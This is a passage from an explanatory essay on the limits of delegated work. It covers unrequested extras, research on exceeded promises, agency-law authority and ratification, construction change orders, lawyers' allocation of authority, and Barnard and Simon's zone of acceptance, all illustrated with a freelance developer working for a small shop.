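Among students who had worked on the expense report in at least one way, it finished fourth, whereas the whole sample had initially put it seventh. The features were close together, so the change is smaller than it sounds. On average the report rose by 0.75 places among students who took responsibility for it, 0.88 among those who specified it and 0.66 among those who ordered its program. It also rose by 0.35 to 0.57 places among students who did the same task on the other feature, though these rises were not statistically significant. Most of those students had worked on the expense report in one of the other tasks, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The report fell by 0.3 places among the ten students who never worked on it, but that group is too small to settle much.

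The 2013 experiment is the most convincing of the three because it found a large difference between randomly assigned groups. All three used students and imaginary projects, so keeping a useless feature had no consequences. They also tested whether people keep features that are already on a list, not whether they invent new ones. In the robot project, the customer had even mentioned the listed features in early meetings. The experiments therefore better explain why developers keep an extra than why they think of it. In the shop's case, they give us reason to doubt the developer's opinion of the Google sign-in once she has spent an afternoon on it.

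### Whether clients reward extras

A developer might accept all these drawbacks if extras reliably made her clients grateful. Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley tested part of whether extras have this effect in *Worth Keeping but Not Exceeding* (2014), which compares how people react to broken, kept and exceeded promises.

The researchers first asked participants to imagine a friend who had promised to comment on a paper. According to Government Executive (2014), participants thought no better of a friend who gave exceptional comments than of one who did just what he had promised. The researchers then asked people to recall real promises. Broken promises had made people less happy than kept ones, but exceeded promises brought no comparable gain in happiness.

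In a further experiment, reported by Chicago Booth, the business school where Epley works, some people actually did extra work. Sixty undergraduates could earn money for each puzzle solved, up to 40. They didn't have time to solve them all alone, so each had a partner who promised to solve ten. The researchers secretly told some partners to solve five, some ten and some fifteen. The students were unhappy with partners who solved five. Those whose partners solved fifteen were no happier than those whose partners solved ten, although the extra puzzles could earn them more money. They also didn't think that partners who solved fifteen had worked any harder.

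Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* charts happiness ratings from the research on a scale from −5 to 5:

| | Promise broken | Promise kept | Promise exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Looking back | −2 | 3 | 3.5 |

At the time, people rated kept promises seven points above broken ones and exceeded promises no higher than kept ones. Looking back, they rated exceeded promises half a point above kept ones. The abstract, which CME Outfitters reprints, attributes the pattern to people overvaluing kept promises, not undervaluing exceeded ones. On that account, the owner is so pleased to have a working login on Friday that anything extra could hardly please him more.

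A post on Big Think complained that a publicity piece had promoted the paper even though it found very little. The complaint has some force, because the main result is that the study found no difference. If the 60 students were split evenly, each group had about 20 people, and a study with groups that small can easily miss a modest benefit. The harm from breaking a promise is much better established than the uselessness of exceeding one. Still, the puzzles were a favourable test for extras, because the partner supplied more of exactly what the student wanted without burdening the student. The Google sign-in, by contrast, is something the owner never mentioned and will have to maintain.

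According to Time, Gneezy also found in one experiment that people are happier when someone exceeds their expectations than when someone merely meets them. She thinks promises work differently because people treat them as social contracts. For the shop, the deadline and the working login are promises, so finishing on Wednesday may earn the developer little extra credit. The owner probably has only a vague expectation about the note listing the developer's changes. An unusually clear note may please him more than an extra feature would, and it adds nothing to the website that he must maintain.

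### Propose, do not add

The best argument for unrequested work is that it can reveal what would be useful, more than that clients are grateful for it. Clients often learn what they want only when they see something working, and the people doing the work notice possibilities that the client can't see. Boehm argued in 1979 that requirements are generally too volatile for teams to fix them all in advance, citing the 25% change at IBM. In 1991 he warned against programmers who code up their "neat ideas" and hope they will fit, but he conceded that this usually works in some well-understood areas, such as spreadsheet applications. Even the troublesome ledger program at New Energy was meant to save the accounts payable team many hours every payroll. If a team punished every departure from the plan, its members might stop looking for such opportunities, and an employer may want staff who look beyond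 their job descriptions.

Stories of successful extras are weak evidence, however, because people remember the one that became a popular product and forget those that were removed. EBSCO's article says that a change of scope can help, but that those involved generally far overestimate the benefits.

Larson and Larson say that project teams should recommend changes and leave the decision to the sponsor or another authorised person. This keeps most of the value of discovery, because developers are still free to notice possible extras.

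Suppose she has ten ideas over two years, and each would cost $3,200 including maintenance. Two would be worth $10,000 each to the shop and the rest nothing, but she can't tell which are which. If she builds all ten, the shop gets $20,000 of value for $32,000, a net loss of $12,000. If she mentions none of them and builds none, the shop neither gains nor loses. If she spends fifteen minutes proposing each one, at a total cost of $250, and the owner picks the two good ones, the shop comes out $13,350 ahead. Even if he picks one good idea and one useless one, the shop still comes out $3,350 ahead.

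The calculation assumes that the owner knows something about his business that the developer doesn't. It works less well when he can't picture the feature from a description. A prototype can help, and Boehm listed prototypes among his remedies for gold-plating. The developer might ask for one paid hour to mock up the new sign-in page and agree to discard the mock-up if he doesn't like it. Proposals also take up the owner's attention, so it makes sense to send minor ideas together. The smallest can go ahead under the change procedure's allowance for small changes.

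A useful proposal gives the cost of owning the feature as well as building it. "I could add Google sign-in for $800" is true but misleading, because it leaves out the $2,400 for upkeep. Shmueli's students badly underestimated development times, so the developer should check her estimate against how long similar work has taken her, and the owner should allow for her enthusiasm. She should also say that she won't build an optional extra unless he replies. Owners of small shops leave many emails unanswered, so if she treated silence as consent, she would soon be adding features without approval again.

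## How the law reads an agent's authority

When an owner doesn't answer emails, the developer also faces decisions that can't wait. On Wednesday evening, the developer discovers why the shop's password-reset emails don't arrive. The shop's free plan with the outside company that delivers them has expired. A paid plan costs $20 a month. The owner is on a long flight, but the developer could buy the plan in a minute, because her administrator's account gives her access to it and the shop's card is on file.

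Buying the plan would differ from the developer's other work because the shop would owe the money. James (2001) notes in *A Legal Basis for Workers as Agents* that an independent contractor is an agent in the narrower legal sense only if she has authority to act on the firm owner's behalf. If the developer has that authority, the purchase binds the shop; otherwise, she may have to pay for the plan herself.

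### What the agent may reasonably believe

Lawyers call the authority she needs actual authority. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an agent has it if, when she acts, she reasonably believes that the principal wants her to act that way, based on his words and conduct towards her. A wish the principal never expressed gives her no authority. Neither does her confidence that he would be pleased, unless something he said or did supports it.

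Section 2.02 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints, extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Someone asked to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account, but a mechanic told to fix a car's brakes may not open a laboratory to develop better ones.

To apply the rule to the email plan, the developer would start with what the owner said. He asked for a working login, and the statement of work includes a working password-reset page. Neither his request nor the statement of work mentions buying anything, but the page can't work unless someone delivers the emails. Her fixed price covers her labour, whereas the subscription is a running cost of the shop, like its electricity. If he had written "don't spend any of the shop's money", she would have no authority to buy the plan, however useful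 it was. She must also read his words the way she knows he uses them, so if he always calls the sign-up form "the login", she has to read his message that way.

She can then use what she knows of his purpose. Suppose he mentioned that a sale starts on Saturday. One month of deliveries plainly serves that purpose. Paying for three years in advance would too, but it would commit him to far more than the sale requires.

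Custom of the trade is part of the context in which a reasonable person reads an instruction, though section 2.02 doesn't mention it by name. An auctioneer may accept bids even if the seller never mentioned them, because an auction consists of taking bids. Custom helps the developer if web developers usually pay small bills and pass on the receipts, but counts against her if they usually ask first.

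Past dealings matter in the same way. Last year she renewed the shop's web address for $30 without asking, and the owner reimbursed and thanked her. She can reasonably take this as a sign that he accepts small renewals, but not that he would accept a contract for thousands of dollars. If he had complained, she would have to take that into account too.

Finally, authority can end without anyone withdrawing it, when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the developer learns that the shop is moving on Thursday to a new system that sends its own emails, she should leave the plan alone. The owner can also revoke her authority at any time, and the revocation takes effect once she has notice of it. He can do this even if he promised not to, though breaking that promise may be a breach of contract, as DeMott notes in *Fiduciary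 Principles in Agency Law*.

An agent's interpretation of an unclear instruction is reasonable only if it takes into account her duty of loyalty to the principal, so she isn't free to choose the reading that suits her. Suppose the delivery company pays developers a commission on its most expensive plan. The developer may not accept the commission unless she tells the owner the relevant facts and he agrees to it, and she certainly can't interpret his instruction based on which plan pays her the commission.

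A loyal agent acts on what the principal wants, which may differ from what is best for him. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015) argues that an agent is an extension of the principal and must read instructions in light of his present wishes. She distinguishes agents from fiduciaries who act as substitutes and pursue a beneficiary's best interests. DeMott led the drafting of the Restatement, so her account of the rule's purpose is close to an insider's. If the developer has reason to think the owner dislikes long commitments, she lacks authority to buy the three-year plan, even if it is excellent value.

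### When the agent goes too far

On Friday the developer signs a three-year, $4,000 hosting contract in the shop's name because faster servers would speed up the product pages. The owner turned down $1,200 of database work for the same purpose the day before, so the developer can't reasonably believe that he wants the contract. She has broken her duty to act only within her actual authority, even though the servers are fast, and he can claim his losses from her.

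Even if the developer had no actual authority, the shop may have to honour the contract if the hosting company reasonably believed that he or she did, and if that belief came from something the owner said or did. This is called apparent authority. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, while apparent authority depends on the outsider's.

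If the owner once wrote to the hosting company, "Our developer handles the hosting now," the shop probably owes the $4,000, and he has to recover it from her. Privately telling her to spend no more than $50 doesn't protect him against a company that didn't know about the limit. But if the company had only her word that she could make the deal, its claim is against her, and the shop owes nothing unless the owner later adopts the deal.

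A principal can also create the appearance of authority by paying bills. Virginia Tech's *Contract Changes*, a textbook chapter on construction law, describes a North Carolina subcontractor who was to be paid extra for digging out rock, provided the main contractor's engineer measured it. The main contractor's site superintendent agreed to let other staff measure it. The main contractor knew this and at first paid the invoices, as it had paid for other work the superintendent ordered orally. Then it refused to pay because its engineer hadn't measured the rock. The appeals court held that the superintendent had authority to change the requirement.

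Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. If the owner dismisses the developer on Monday without telling the hosting company, an order she places on Tuesday may still bind the shop. The risk falls on the owner, who can prevent this with one email, rather than on the company, which has no way of knowing that he dismissed her.

The US government gets more protection. Virginia Tech's chapter quotes a Veterans Administration appeals board, which called it a long-standing principle that employees without actual authority can't bind the government. The contractor in that case had attended meetings and carried out inspections on the orders of an official titled "project coordinator". The board accepted that the firm had acted in good faith but still refused to make the government pay. SmallGovCon's *CORs Weren't Authorized To Order Additional Work* reports a similar outcome for Baistar, which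 said contracting officers' representatives had told it to clear snow and ice outside its contract.

A principal who likes the result of an agent's unauthorised act can ratify it afterwards, which gives it the same effect as if the agent had had authority all along. The owner could ratify the hosting contract by telling the company that he accepts it, or by moving the shop onto the new servers. He generally has to know the important facts first, and he can't keep the discount while rejecting the three-year term. He can no longer ratify if the hosting company backs out before he does so.

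Ratification usually also frees the agent from liability to the principal, so an agent may be tempted to act first and hope for approval. But the principal decides whether to ratify only after seeing the result. In a Postal Service case in Virginia Tech's chapter, an inspector who thought he could approve minor changes relaxed the specifications for a building. The contracting officer found out after the work was finished and declined to ratify the change, and the contractor could not rely on the inspector's approval.

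### Extra work and who pays for it

Authority determines what an agent can commit the principal to. When a contractor does more work than the contract requires, the dispute is usually about payment, and contract law governs it. Many of the leading cases come from construction.

The changes clause in federal contracts lets an agency order changes without the contractor's consent, and many other contracts copy it. The construction version, as printed in Virginia Tech's chapter, limits these orders to the "general scope" of the contract, which the chapter explains as the size, type and purpose of the work that both sides had in mind when they signed. An agency that ordered a parking lot can change its layout but can't add a boiler house. Extra paving would normally be acceptable, though probably not if it doubled or tripled the price.

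Sometimes the client insists that the extra work was already part of the job. If the contractor does the work and later proves the client wrong, a court treats the instruction as a change order that the client never acknowledged, known as a constructive change. The contractor must show that the work went beyond the contract and that the client ordered it, by words or conduct, rather than just suggesting it.

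One Army contract required new telephone cable along three miles of wharves but didn't specify how to attach it. The contractor planned to strap the cable to the guardrails. The contracting officer insisted that it run underneath, which meant drilling 15,000 holes in reinforced concrete. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over military contracts, granted the contractor more money and time. The contract had left the method open, so the officer changed its terms by ruling out the cheaper method.

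Under the federal clause, a contractor generally can't recover costs it incurred for such a change more than 20 days before giving written notice.

A cardinal change is a change so large or different that it falls outside the contract's general scope. The contractor may refuse it. On public projects, such a change is illegal even if both sides want it, because other firms never had the chance to bid on the added work. A long series of modest changes can have the same effect as a single cardinal change. While a contractor was modernising a paper mill for a guaranteed maximum price, the owner put more than 16,000 hours into redesign and mostly ignored the requirement for written change orders. A California appeals court decided that the owner had abandoned the original contract, and the contractor recovered all its direct costs, plus reasonable overhead and profit.

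The law is much less generous to a contractor who adds work that nobody ordered. Courts call such a contractor a volunteer, and a volunteer can't make the client pay. An Illinois opinion in the Caselaw Access Project lists what a contractor must prove to recover for an extra:

- The work was outside the contract.
- The owner ordered it.
- The owner agreed, by words or conduct, to pay for it.
- The contractor didn't provide it as a "voluntary act".
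- The contractor's own mistakes didn't make it necessary.

Another Illinois opinion in the same archive requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally use. An Illinois court also explained that builders must announce an extra while the owner can still decide against the expense. The builder in that case had announced one only at the closing, when the house was finished.

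The developer's surprise Google sign-in fails this test because the owner never ordered it. The nine small requests he sent her are harder to classify. He ordered them, but she agreed without mentioning money, so an Illinois court might doubt that he agreed to pay. Her chances look better under New Jersey Courts' *Charge 4.30B*, a jury instruction that gives a builder the reasonable value of extras the owner requested if the parties didn't agree on a price. Her three hours would be worth about $300, although the commentary still calls for an express or implied agreement that the builder would be paid.

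Volunteering work can be expensive, as a decision from May 2026 shows. Futures, Inc. ran a website that matched military personnel with civilian jobs, and from about 2011 Army officials discussed making it the Army's main employment portal. The company supported the site for years and later claimed about $24 million. According to Saliman (2026), in *ASBCA Rejects Contractor's $24 Million Claim for "Gratis" Performance*, the Armed Services Board rejected the claim, finding that both sides may have expected a contract but never made one. No contracting officer had awarded anything, and Futures had sent no invoices during the years in question. The board concluded that the company had worked for nothing in the hope of winning a contract later.

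By contrast, an Arkansas homeowner's own conduct obliged him to pay. He had given his builder inaccurate information about ground levels, which made many changes necessary. His contract required written authorisation for changes, but he ordered them orally and made progress payments for some. He later refused a payment because nothing was in writing. In 1993 the Supreme Court of Arkansas ruled for the builder, because the owner had known about the changes, agreed to them and kept approving more, and so could no longer rely on the clause.

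Conduct like this doesn't always bind a public body. In a 1984 Ohio case, a county engineer told a contractor to blast through unexpected sandstone and track the cost, then watched the work. The county commission refused to pay for most of it, and an appeals court upheld the refusal because state law required written authorisation and the commission's approval. According to Virginia Tech's chapter, courts in most other disputes order payment when the client approved the work, let it proceed and knew the contractor expected to be paid for it.

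### Lawyers and their clients

Lawyers' professional rules divide authority between lawyer and client by subject. Under Model Rule 1.2(a), reprinted in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), the client decides the objectives of the case, and the lawyer must consult the client about the means. The lawyer may take any action the client impliedly authorised by hiring her for the case.

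Suppose the shop owner sues a supplier over $10,000 of faulty stock. His lawyer can give the other side another week to produce documents, or choose which witness to call first, without asking him. But if the supplier offers $9,500 on the morning of the trial, she has to ask him, even if she thinks he should obviously accept, because the rule leaves the decision to settle to the client. In a criminal case, the client also decides what plea to enter, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

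A lawyer's implied authority also covers only the matter the client hired them to handle. Open Casebook describes a 2018 case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina, Inc.*, in which a tax and estate-planning attorney signed a hospital admission form that included an arbitration agreement. The court held that he lacked authority to do so. Giving up the right to sue a hospital isn't incidental to planning someone's estate.

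States describe the division of authority between client and lawyer differently. The Massachusetts version of *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2* gives the client ultimate authority over the purposes of the case and requires consultation on the means. New Hampshire removed the Model Rule's list of decisions reserved for clients. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer* explains that the list is "by no means exclusive", since other client decisions may bind the lawyer depending on the facts. The commentary to Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.2* gives lawyer and client shared authority over both purposes and means. The client makes the final decision on purposes, but the lawyer need not use a particular method just because the client wants it.

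The same decision can be a means to one person and an objective to another. In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), a defence lawyer told the jury that his client had killed three people, although the client had insisted throughout that he was innocent. The lawyer saw the admission as a tactic, hoping that candour would save his client from a death sentence. The US Supreme Court held that maintaining one's innocence is an objective, for the client to decide, and that the client must have a new trial. Three justices dissented.

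Less dramatic cases raise the same difficulty. If the shop owner wants to win his lawsuit but refuses to let his lawyer call his sister as a witness, he is choosing a means, yet he may care more about that choice than about the $10,000. The official comment to the Model Rule says that lawyers usually defer to clients about expense and harm to other people, but it doesn't prescribe how to resolve a disagreement.

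### Reasonable at the time

Agency law, the cases on unclear contracts and the lawyers' rules all rely heavily on a reasonable reading of what the principal wants. For actual authority, the Restatement applies that reading as of the moment the agent decides how to act, so the developer can have authority and still be wrong. If the owner signed up with a different email company just before his flight and didn't tell her, her $20 purchase wasted money, but she had authority to make it. Likewise, signing the hosting contract was a breach even if the contract later saves the shop a lot of money.

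Judges and juries have to reconstruct that moment after they know what happened next. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of this knowledge in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group of people whether a city should take precautions against a flood, and three-quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify them. Another group considered similar evidence after learning that a flood had happened, and most found the city negligent for not acting. An attempt to correct for hindsight made no significant difference. The experiment concerned negligence, not authority, but a judge who knows that a purchase ended badly could similarly decide that the agent should have seen it coming.

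An agent can partly protect herself by recording what she knew. On Wednesday night the developer might write: "The reset emails stopped because the plan expired. I've bought one month for $20, and you can cancel at any time." A court could see from the message what she understood at the time. More usefully, the owner could object before a mistake cost more than $20.

The law can also avoid the problem with a fixed rule. If only a contracting officer can change a federal contract, a judge has to determine who gave the order, not what the contractor reasonably believed. Hindsight is much less likely to distort that decision. But a contractor who makes an honest and understandable mistake about an official's powers may go unpaid, as the firm that obeyed the "project coordinator" did.

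## The zone of acceptance: which orders employees follow without question

Suppose the developer gives up freelancing and takes a salaried job at the shop, where the owner can move her from the database to packing parcels. He wouldn't sue her for refusing to pack parcels for an afternoon, so he relies on her to do what he asks. She usually does, without considering whether packing is a sensible use of a programmer's time.

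### Barnard on consent

Chester Barnard, who ran a telephone company, tried to explain this kind of compliance in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). He argued that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it, so an owner whose staff ignore him has no authority despite his position.

You On AI Encyclopedia's *Acceptance Theory of Authority* lists Barnard's four conditions for accepting an order. The employee must understand the order, believe that it fits the organisation's purpose, believe that it is compatible with her own interests, and be able to carry it out. If the owner writes "sort out the thing from last week", the developer may not know what he means. If he tells her to delete the shop's order records, she will probably assume he has made a mistake. The third condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the wording that Raith (2023) quotes in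 *Employee or Contractor?* refers to a person's interest as a whole. An employee can find packing dull and still accept an order to do it because she wants to keep the job.

Barnard didn't think employees check these conditions for every order. In a passage quoted in *Leadership Styles of Elementary School Principals and the Professional Zone of Acceptance* (Danyluk, 1984), he imagined arranging all the orders an employee might receive by how acceptable she finds them. She will certainly disobey some. Others are barely acceptable or barely unacceptable. The rest are unquestionably acceptable, and Barnard called these the zone of indifference because she doesn't much care which of them she is given. The developer might refuse to clean the owner's house and hesitate to work on the Sunday before Christmas, but pack parcels without question.

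The orders in an employee's zone of acceptance are roughly those she expected when she took the job. If the owner mentioned packing at the interview, she probably won't complain when he asks her to do it in December.

The width of the zone also depends on what she gets from the job. According to Barnard, the further the inducements, such as pay and pleasant company, exceed the burdens, the more orders she will accept. After a good pay rise, she may work that Sunday without hesitating. If the owner cuts her holidays, she may start to argue about the parcels. He can't widen the zone by ordering her to accept more, because she could refuse that order too.

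Colleagues also affect which orders an employee accepts. Danyluk quotes the sociologists Blau and Scott, who argued in 1962 that subordinates suspend their own judgement more because of pressure from one another than because of anything the superior does. If everyone else at the shop packs parcels in December, a developer who refuses will have to explain herself to them as well as to the owner.

Herbert Simon took up the idea in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). In his account, a subordinate accepts authority when he "holds in abeyance his own critical faculties" and treats the command itself as his reason to act. This separates authority from persuasion. The developer accepts the owner's authority if she packs because he told her to, but she follows her own judgement if he convinces her that packing is the best use of her afternoon.

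Danyluk thinks Simon renamed the "zone of indifference" the "zone of acceptance" to bring out the positive side of the idea. The new name also fits more cases, because people often accept orders they aren't indifferent to. For example, the developer may much prefer programming to packing but still pack when the owner asks.

### Simon's model of the employment contract

Simon's 1951 model explains why an employer and a worker would both agree to such a zone, and where they would set its limits. The worker can perform any one of several tasks. Each task x has a value to the employer, V(x), and a cost to the worker, C(x), which covers effort, boredom and whatever else she could have done with the time. If the wage is w, then:

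Employer's gain = V(x) − w

Worker's gain = w − C(x)

The wage cancels out when we add the two gains, so the total they have to share is V(x) − C(x). (Simon's own equations also allow the two sides to value money differently.)

The parties to a contract learn what each task will be worth after they sign but before the work starts. Under a sales contract, they choose one task at signing and fix a price for it. Under an employment contract, they fix a wage and a set of tasks, and the employer picks a task from the set once he knows more. This is a peculiar kind of purchase, because nothing changes hands at signing and the worker then works under orders, as the abstract of *What Is the Difference between an Employment Contract and a Sales Contract?* (2020), a Japanese review of Simon's paper, points out. *Complexity and Contract* summarises Simon's argument that the employment contract is attractive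 because the decision can wait until the uncertainty is over.

Suppose task A is work on the website and task B is packing parcels. On a quiet day, A is worth 10 to the owner and B is worth 4. On a busy day, A is worth 4 and B is worth 10. The two kinds of day are equally likely, and either task costs the developer 3.

If the contract fixes task A, the owner gets an average value of 7. Subtracting 3 for the developer's effort leaves a total of 4. If the owner can choose the task on the day, he always gets 10, and the total is 7. The freedom to choose is therefore worth 3, and it leaves the developer no worse off because she finds the two tasks equally tiresome.

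Now suppose she hates packing, so task B costs her c, which is more than 3. The owner pays the same wage either way, so he will still order packing on every busy day. Her average cost is then (3 + c)/2, and the total is 10 − (3 + c)/2.

| Cost of packing to the developer | Total if the contract fixes A | Total if the owner chooses | Extra wage she needs to let him choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
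| 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Being able to choose raises the owner's average value from 7 to 10, so he can pay up to 3 more. If packing costs her 7, he can pay the extra 2 and still come out ahead. If it costs her more than 9, no wage would make both better off than they would be under a contract for website work alone, so they should leave packing out of the set. That puts it outside her zone of acceptance.

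The calculation also works when busy days are less common. If q is the chance of a busy day, and q is no more than one half, then:

Advantage of letting the owner choose = q × (9 − c)

On a busy day, switching from the website to packing makes the owner 6 better off and the developer c − 3 worse off, for a net gain of 9 − c. The two parts of the formula match the two general conditions in Simon's paper. An employer has reason to pay for the right to choose only if he can't predict which task he will want. If q is zero, he might as well buy website work. The worker will agree only if she doesn't much mind which task he picks, or if he compensates her for the risk of getting one she dislikes. So we should expect wide zones where the employer's needs are unpredictable and the worker has little preference among the possible tasks.

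The case in the last row goes wrong because the owner considers only his own interests. On a busy day he orders packing even though it is worth 10 to him and avoiding it is worth 11 to her. If she could trust him not to do that, they could leave packing in the contract for days when she minds it less. He has no reason to hold back if they deal with each other for only a day, but he does if he will still need her next month.

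### Measuring the zone in schools

Employees follow orders inside the zone without argument, which makes the zone hard to observe. Many attempts to measure it come from schools, where principals direct teachers who expect to use their own professional judgement.

In 1971 Clear and Seager found that school administrators consistently wanted more influence over teachers than the teachers considered legitimate. Danyluk reports that what teachers would accept depended on the subject. They readily accepted direction about keeping the school running, such as completing reports and attending meetings. They accepted very little about their personal lives, and administrators didn't try to influence them there. Their zone of acceptance was also narrow for professional matters, such as how to discipline pupils or which teaching materials to use, and neither side had settled views on these.

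Kunz and Hoy focused on professional matters in a 1976 study of 50 New Jersey high schools. Kunz wrote a questionnaire, the Professional Zone of Acceptance Inventory, that listed 30 areas in which a principal might decide alone. Teachers marked how often they would comply in each area, from 1 for never to 5 for always, and a higher total meant a wider zone. A shorter version for elementary schools includes how to group students into classes and how to conduct meetings with parents. When 54 teachers completed the original questionnaire twice, a week apart, their two sets of scores correlated closely (0.91).

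The 380 teachers in the study also rated their principals on two dimensions of leadership. "Initiating structure" means setting out roles, procedures and lines of communication. "Consideration" means warmth, trust and respect. Kunz and Hoy expected both to widen the zone, following Barnard's idea that people accept more orders when they get more from the organisation.

Principals who scored high on one dimension tended to score high on the other, so the researchers calculated how each was related to the zone while holding the other constant. Structure was clearly related to the zone, while consideration had almost no relationship with it. Danyluk repeated the study in elementary schools in one British Columbia district and got a different result.

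| | Kunz and Hoy | Danyluk |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 50 high schools | 25 elementary schools |
| Teachers | 380 | 149 |
| Correlation of structure with the zone | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Correlation of consideration with the zone | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Danyluk suggested that elementary principals' manner matters more because they deal with teachers more directly. Teachers may also have valued a considerate principal because the district had just closed its schools for five days and they were worried about losing their jobs. Both explanations are guesses, and with only 25 principals, the study can't establish that consideration mattered more than structure. The more consistent result is that teachers accepted more decisions from principals who organised the work clearly.

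The differences were modest. Danyluk's version had 15 questions and a maximum score of 75. Teachers averaged 58.6 under principals who were strong on both dimensions and 53.1 under principals who were weak on both. That is about 3.9 per question compared with 3.5, where 3 means "occasionally" and 4 means "often".

Later studies partly support this picture. Hoy and Leverette Brown (1988), in *Leadership Behavior of Principals and the Zone of Acceptance of Elementary Teachers*, found in 46 elementary schools that teachers tended to have a wide zone when their principals combined structure and consideration. Teachers' personal characteristics mattered less than the researchers had predicted. Greenwood (1990), in *An Investigation of Teachers' Sense of Efficacy, Principal Leadership Behaviors*, surveyed 400 teachers in Montana, and 80% replied. Teachers who were confident in their teaching, or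 in their ability to influence their superiors, did not accept fewer decisions from above. In New Jersey, however, the zone varied with teachers' sex, subject and level of degree, but not with their age or experience.

These findings rest on teachers' predictions of their own behaviour. A teacher who says she would "often" comply with decisions about discipline may behave differently when given a particular order. The same teachers also rated the principal, so someone who liked him might have answered both sets of questions generously. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a principal may find it easier to be warm towards teachers who do as he asks.

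The questionnaire also doesn't quite match Simon's definition. A teacher who complies automatically gets the same score as one who thinks an order over, resents it and complies anyway, though only the first has suspended her judgement. The scores are therefore a better measure of how far principals can expect compliance than of how much teachers question orders.

### Are employers any different from customers?

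In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that employers have any special authority. In their view, an employer who tells a secretary to type a letter instead of filing a document is like a customer who tells a grocer to sell him tuna instead of bread. The employer and the secretary are continually renegotiating, and each can walk away. If she refuses, he can fire or sue her, just as a customer can stop buying from a grocer or sue him. *Authority and Hierarchy*, a later defence of this position, even argues that whether we call a contract "employment" or "market exchange" makes no difference to its economic implications.

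The objection exposes a gap in Simon's model, which compares fixing the task now with letting the employer choose later. The shop owner could also wait until morning, see whether the day is busy, and then offer the developer a price for packing. In the example, they would again get a total of 7, and she would never have to take an order.

Barnard also thought that authority depends on consent, so he could have accepted part of this. But he would have disagreed that employer and employee renegotiate with every order. Within the zone, the employee has already decided to follow orders, and she doesn't reconsider her job each time someone hands her a letter.

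One reply, in the blog post *just for fun theory of firm 9* (2009), is that an employer who fires his secretary keeps the office equipment, whereas a grocer who loses a customer keeps the shop. The secretary may need that equipment to be productive, so she can lose more by being fired than a grocer loses when a customer leaves. Control over such assets is central to the theory of incomplete contracts.

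Another reply builds on Coase's point about the cost of separate bargains. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) argue that bargaining over short-term arrangements is the crucial cost of using markets, so haggling every morning would use up some of the 7. This explains why people might prefer employment, but not why an employee obeys an order she dislikes.

Raith explains obedience by treating employment as a relational contract, which no court enforces and which lasts because both sides want it to continue. He grants that an employer can punish disobedience only by dismissal. But an employee who refuses an order breaks a promise and may lose a valuable relationship, whereas a contractor who declines a job has broken no promise.

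Suppose packing the parcels is always worth 10 to the owner. It costs the developer 2 on half of all days and 8 on the rest, and only she knows which kind of day it is. If she is a contractor, he can offer her 8 every morning, which she will always accept, leaving him 2. If he offers only 2, he averages 4 a day, but she accepts on only half the days and the parcels stay unpacked on the others.

If she is an employee, obeying costs her 5 on average, so a wage of 5 would just cover it. But on a bad day obeying costs her 8 and she would rather refuse, so the owner has to pay her enough to make the job worth keeping. Suppose she loses the day's pay and the job if she refuses, and values a gain tomorrow at 90% of the same gain today. A wage of 5.3 is then just enough. Obeying on a bad day costs her 2.7 more than she earns, but the extra 0.3 she can expect on each future day is worth 2.7 to her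 in total. The owner keeps an average of 4.7 a day, more than he could get from daily offers.

If she valued tomorrow only half as much as today, he would have to pay her 6.5. He would keep 3.5, so he would do better to hire her by the day. Like Barnard's inducements, the extra wage widens the zone to include packing on bad days, provided she cares enough about the future of the job.

Raith also disagrees with Simon about what employment is for. Simon thought it was useful because it let the employer adapt to events. Raith argues that contractors can adapt just as well. A freelance computer specialist, for example, will work on the database or the website, whichever the client needs that day. In Raith's view, an employee differs from a contractor by promising to be available, which matters even if the job consists of a single task. Employees often have several tasks, on this account, because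 a firm will pay a regular wage only to someone who always has something to do. The shop may not need a full-time packer or a full-time programmer, but it can keep one person busy doing both jobs.

Raith's argument is theoretical, though he supports its assumptions with historical evidence about early factory work. It is the best of these answers to Alchian and Demsetz because it accepts their point about sanctions and still explains why an employee's position differs from a grocer's. It also makes the employee's consent look less free than it does in Barnard. Raith assumes the worker has no savings and shows that employment can be more profitable for the employer even when it is less efficient overall, because the employer keeps gains that would have gone to a contractor. A worker who can't afford to lose her job may accept a very wide range of orders.

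### The danger of not asking

The developer's habit of following routine orders saves time, but it also removes a check on bad ones. Suppose the owner asks her to export the shop's customer list, as he does every month, but this time tells her to send it to a friend who sells diet pills. The order looks almost the same as last month's, so if she has stopped judging such orders on their merits, she may send the list before she realizes that the customers never agreed to this.

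Simon's model leaves out the problem because it counts only the gains of the employer and the worker. In the earlier example, each task costs the developer 3. If task B also does 8 worth of harm to customers, she and the owner still get a total of 7 between them when he is free to choose. But he orders task B half the time, so the average harm is 4 and the total for everyone is only 3. A contract for task A alone would have produced 4. A task can therefore be well inside the zone that suits both parties and still be one she should refuse.

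Barnard's critics and admirers disagree about how far his theory encourages such obedience. The abstract of *Incorporating the contrary* describes his whole framework, including his account of authority, as an attempt to legitimate the dominance of formal organisations in society. *Chester Barnard's moral persuasion, authenticity, and trust* presents the same account as a model of leadership by moral persuasion. The theory is compatible with both readings. Barnard's conditions leave an employee free to reject an order, but they cover the organisation's purpose and her own interests, not harm to outsiders. She therefore has grounds to refuse a harmful order only if it conflicts with that purpose or with her interests, though she may count following her conscience among them.

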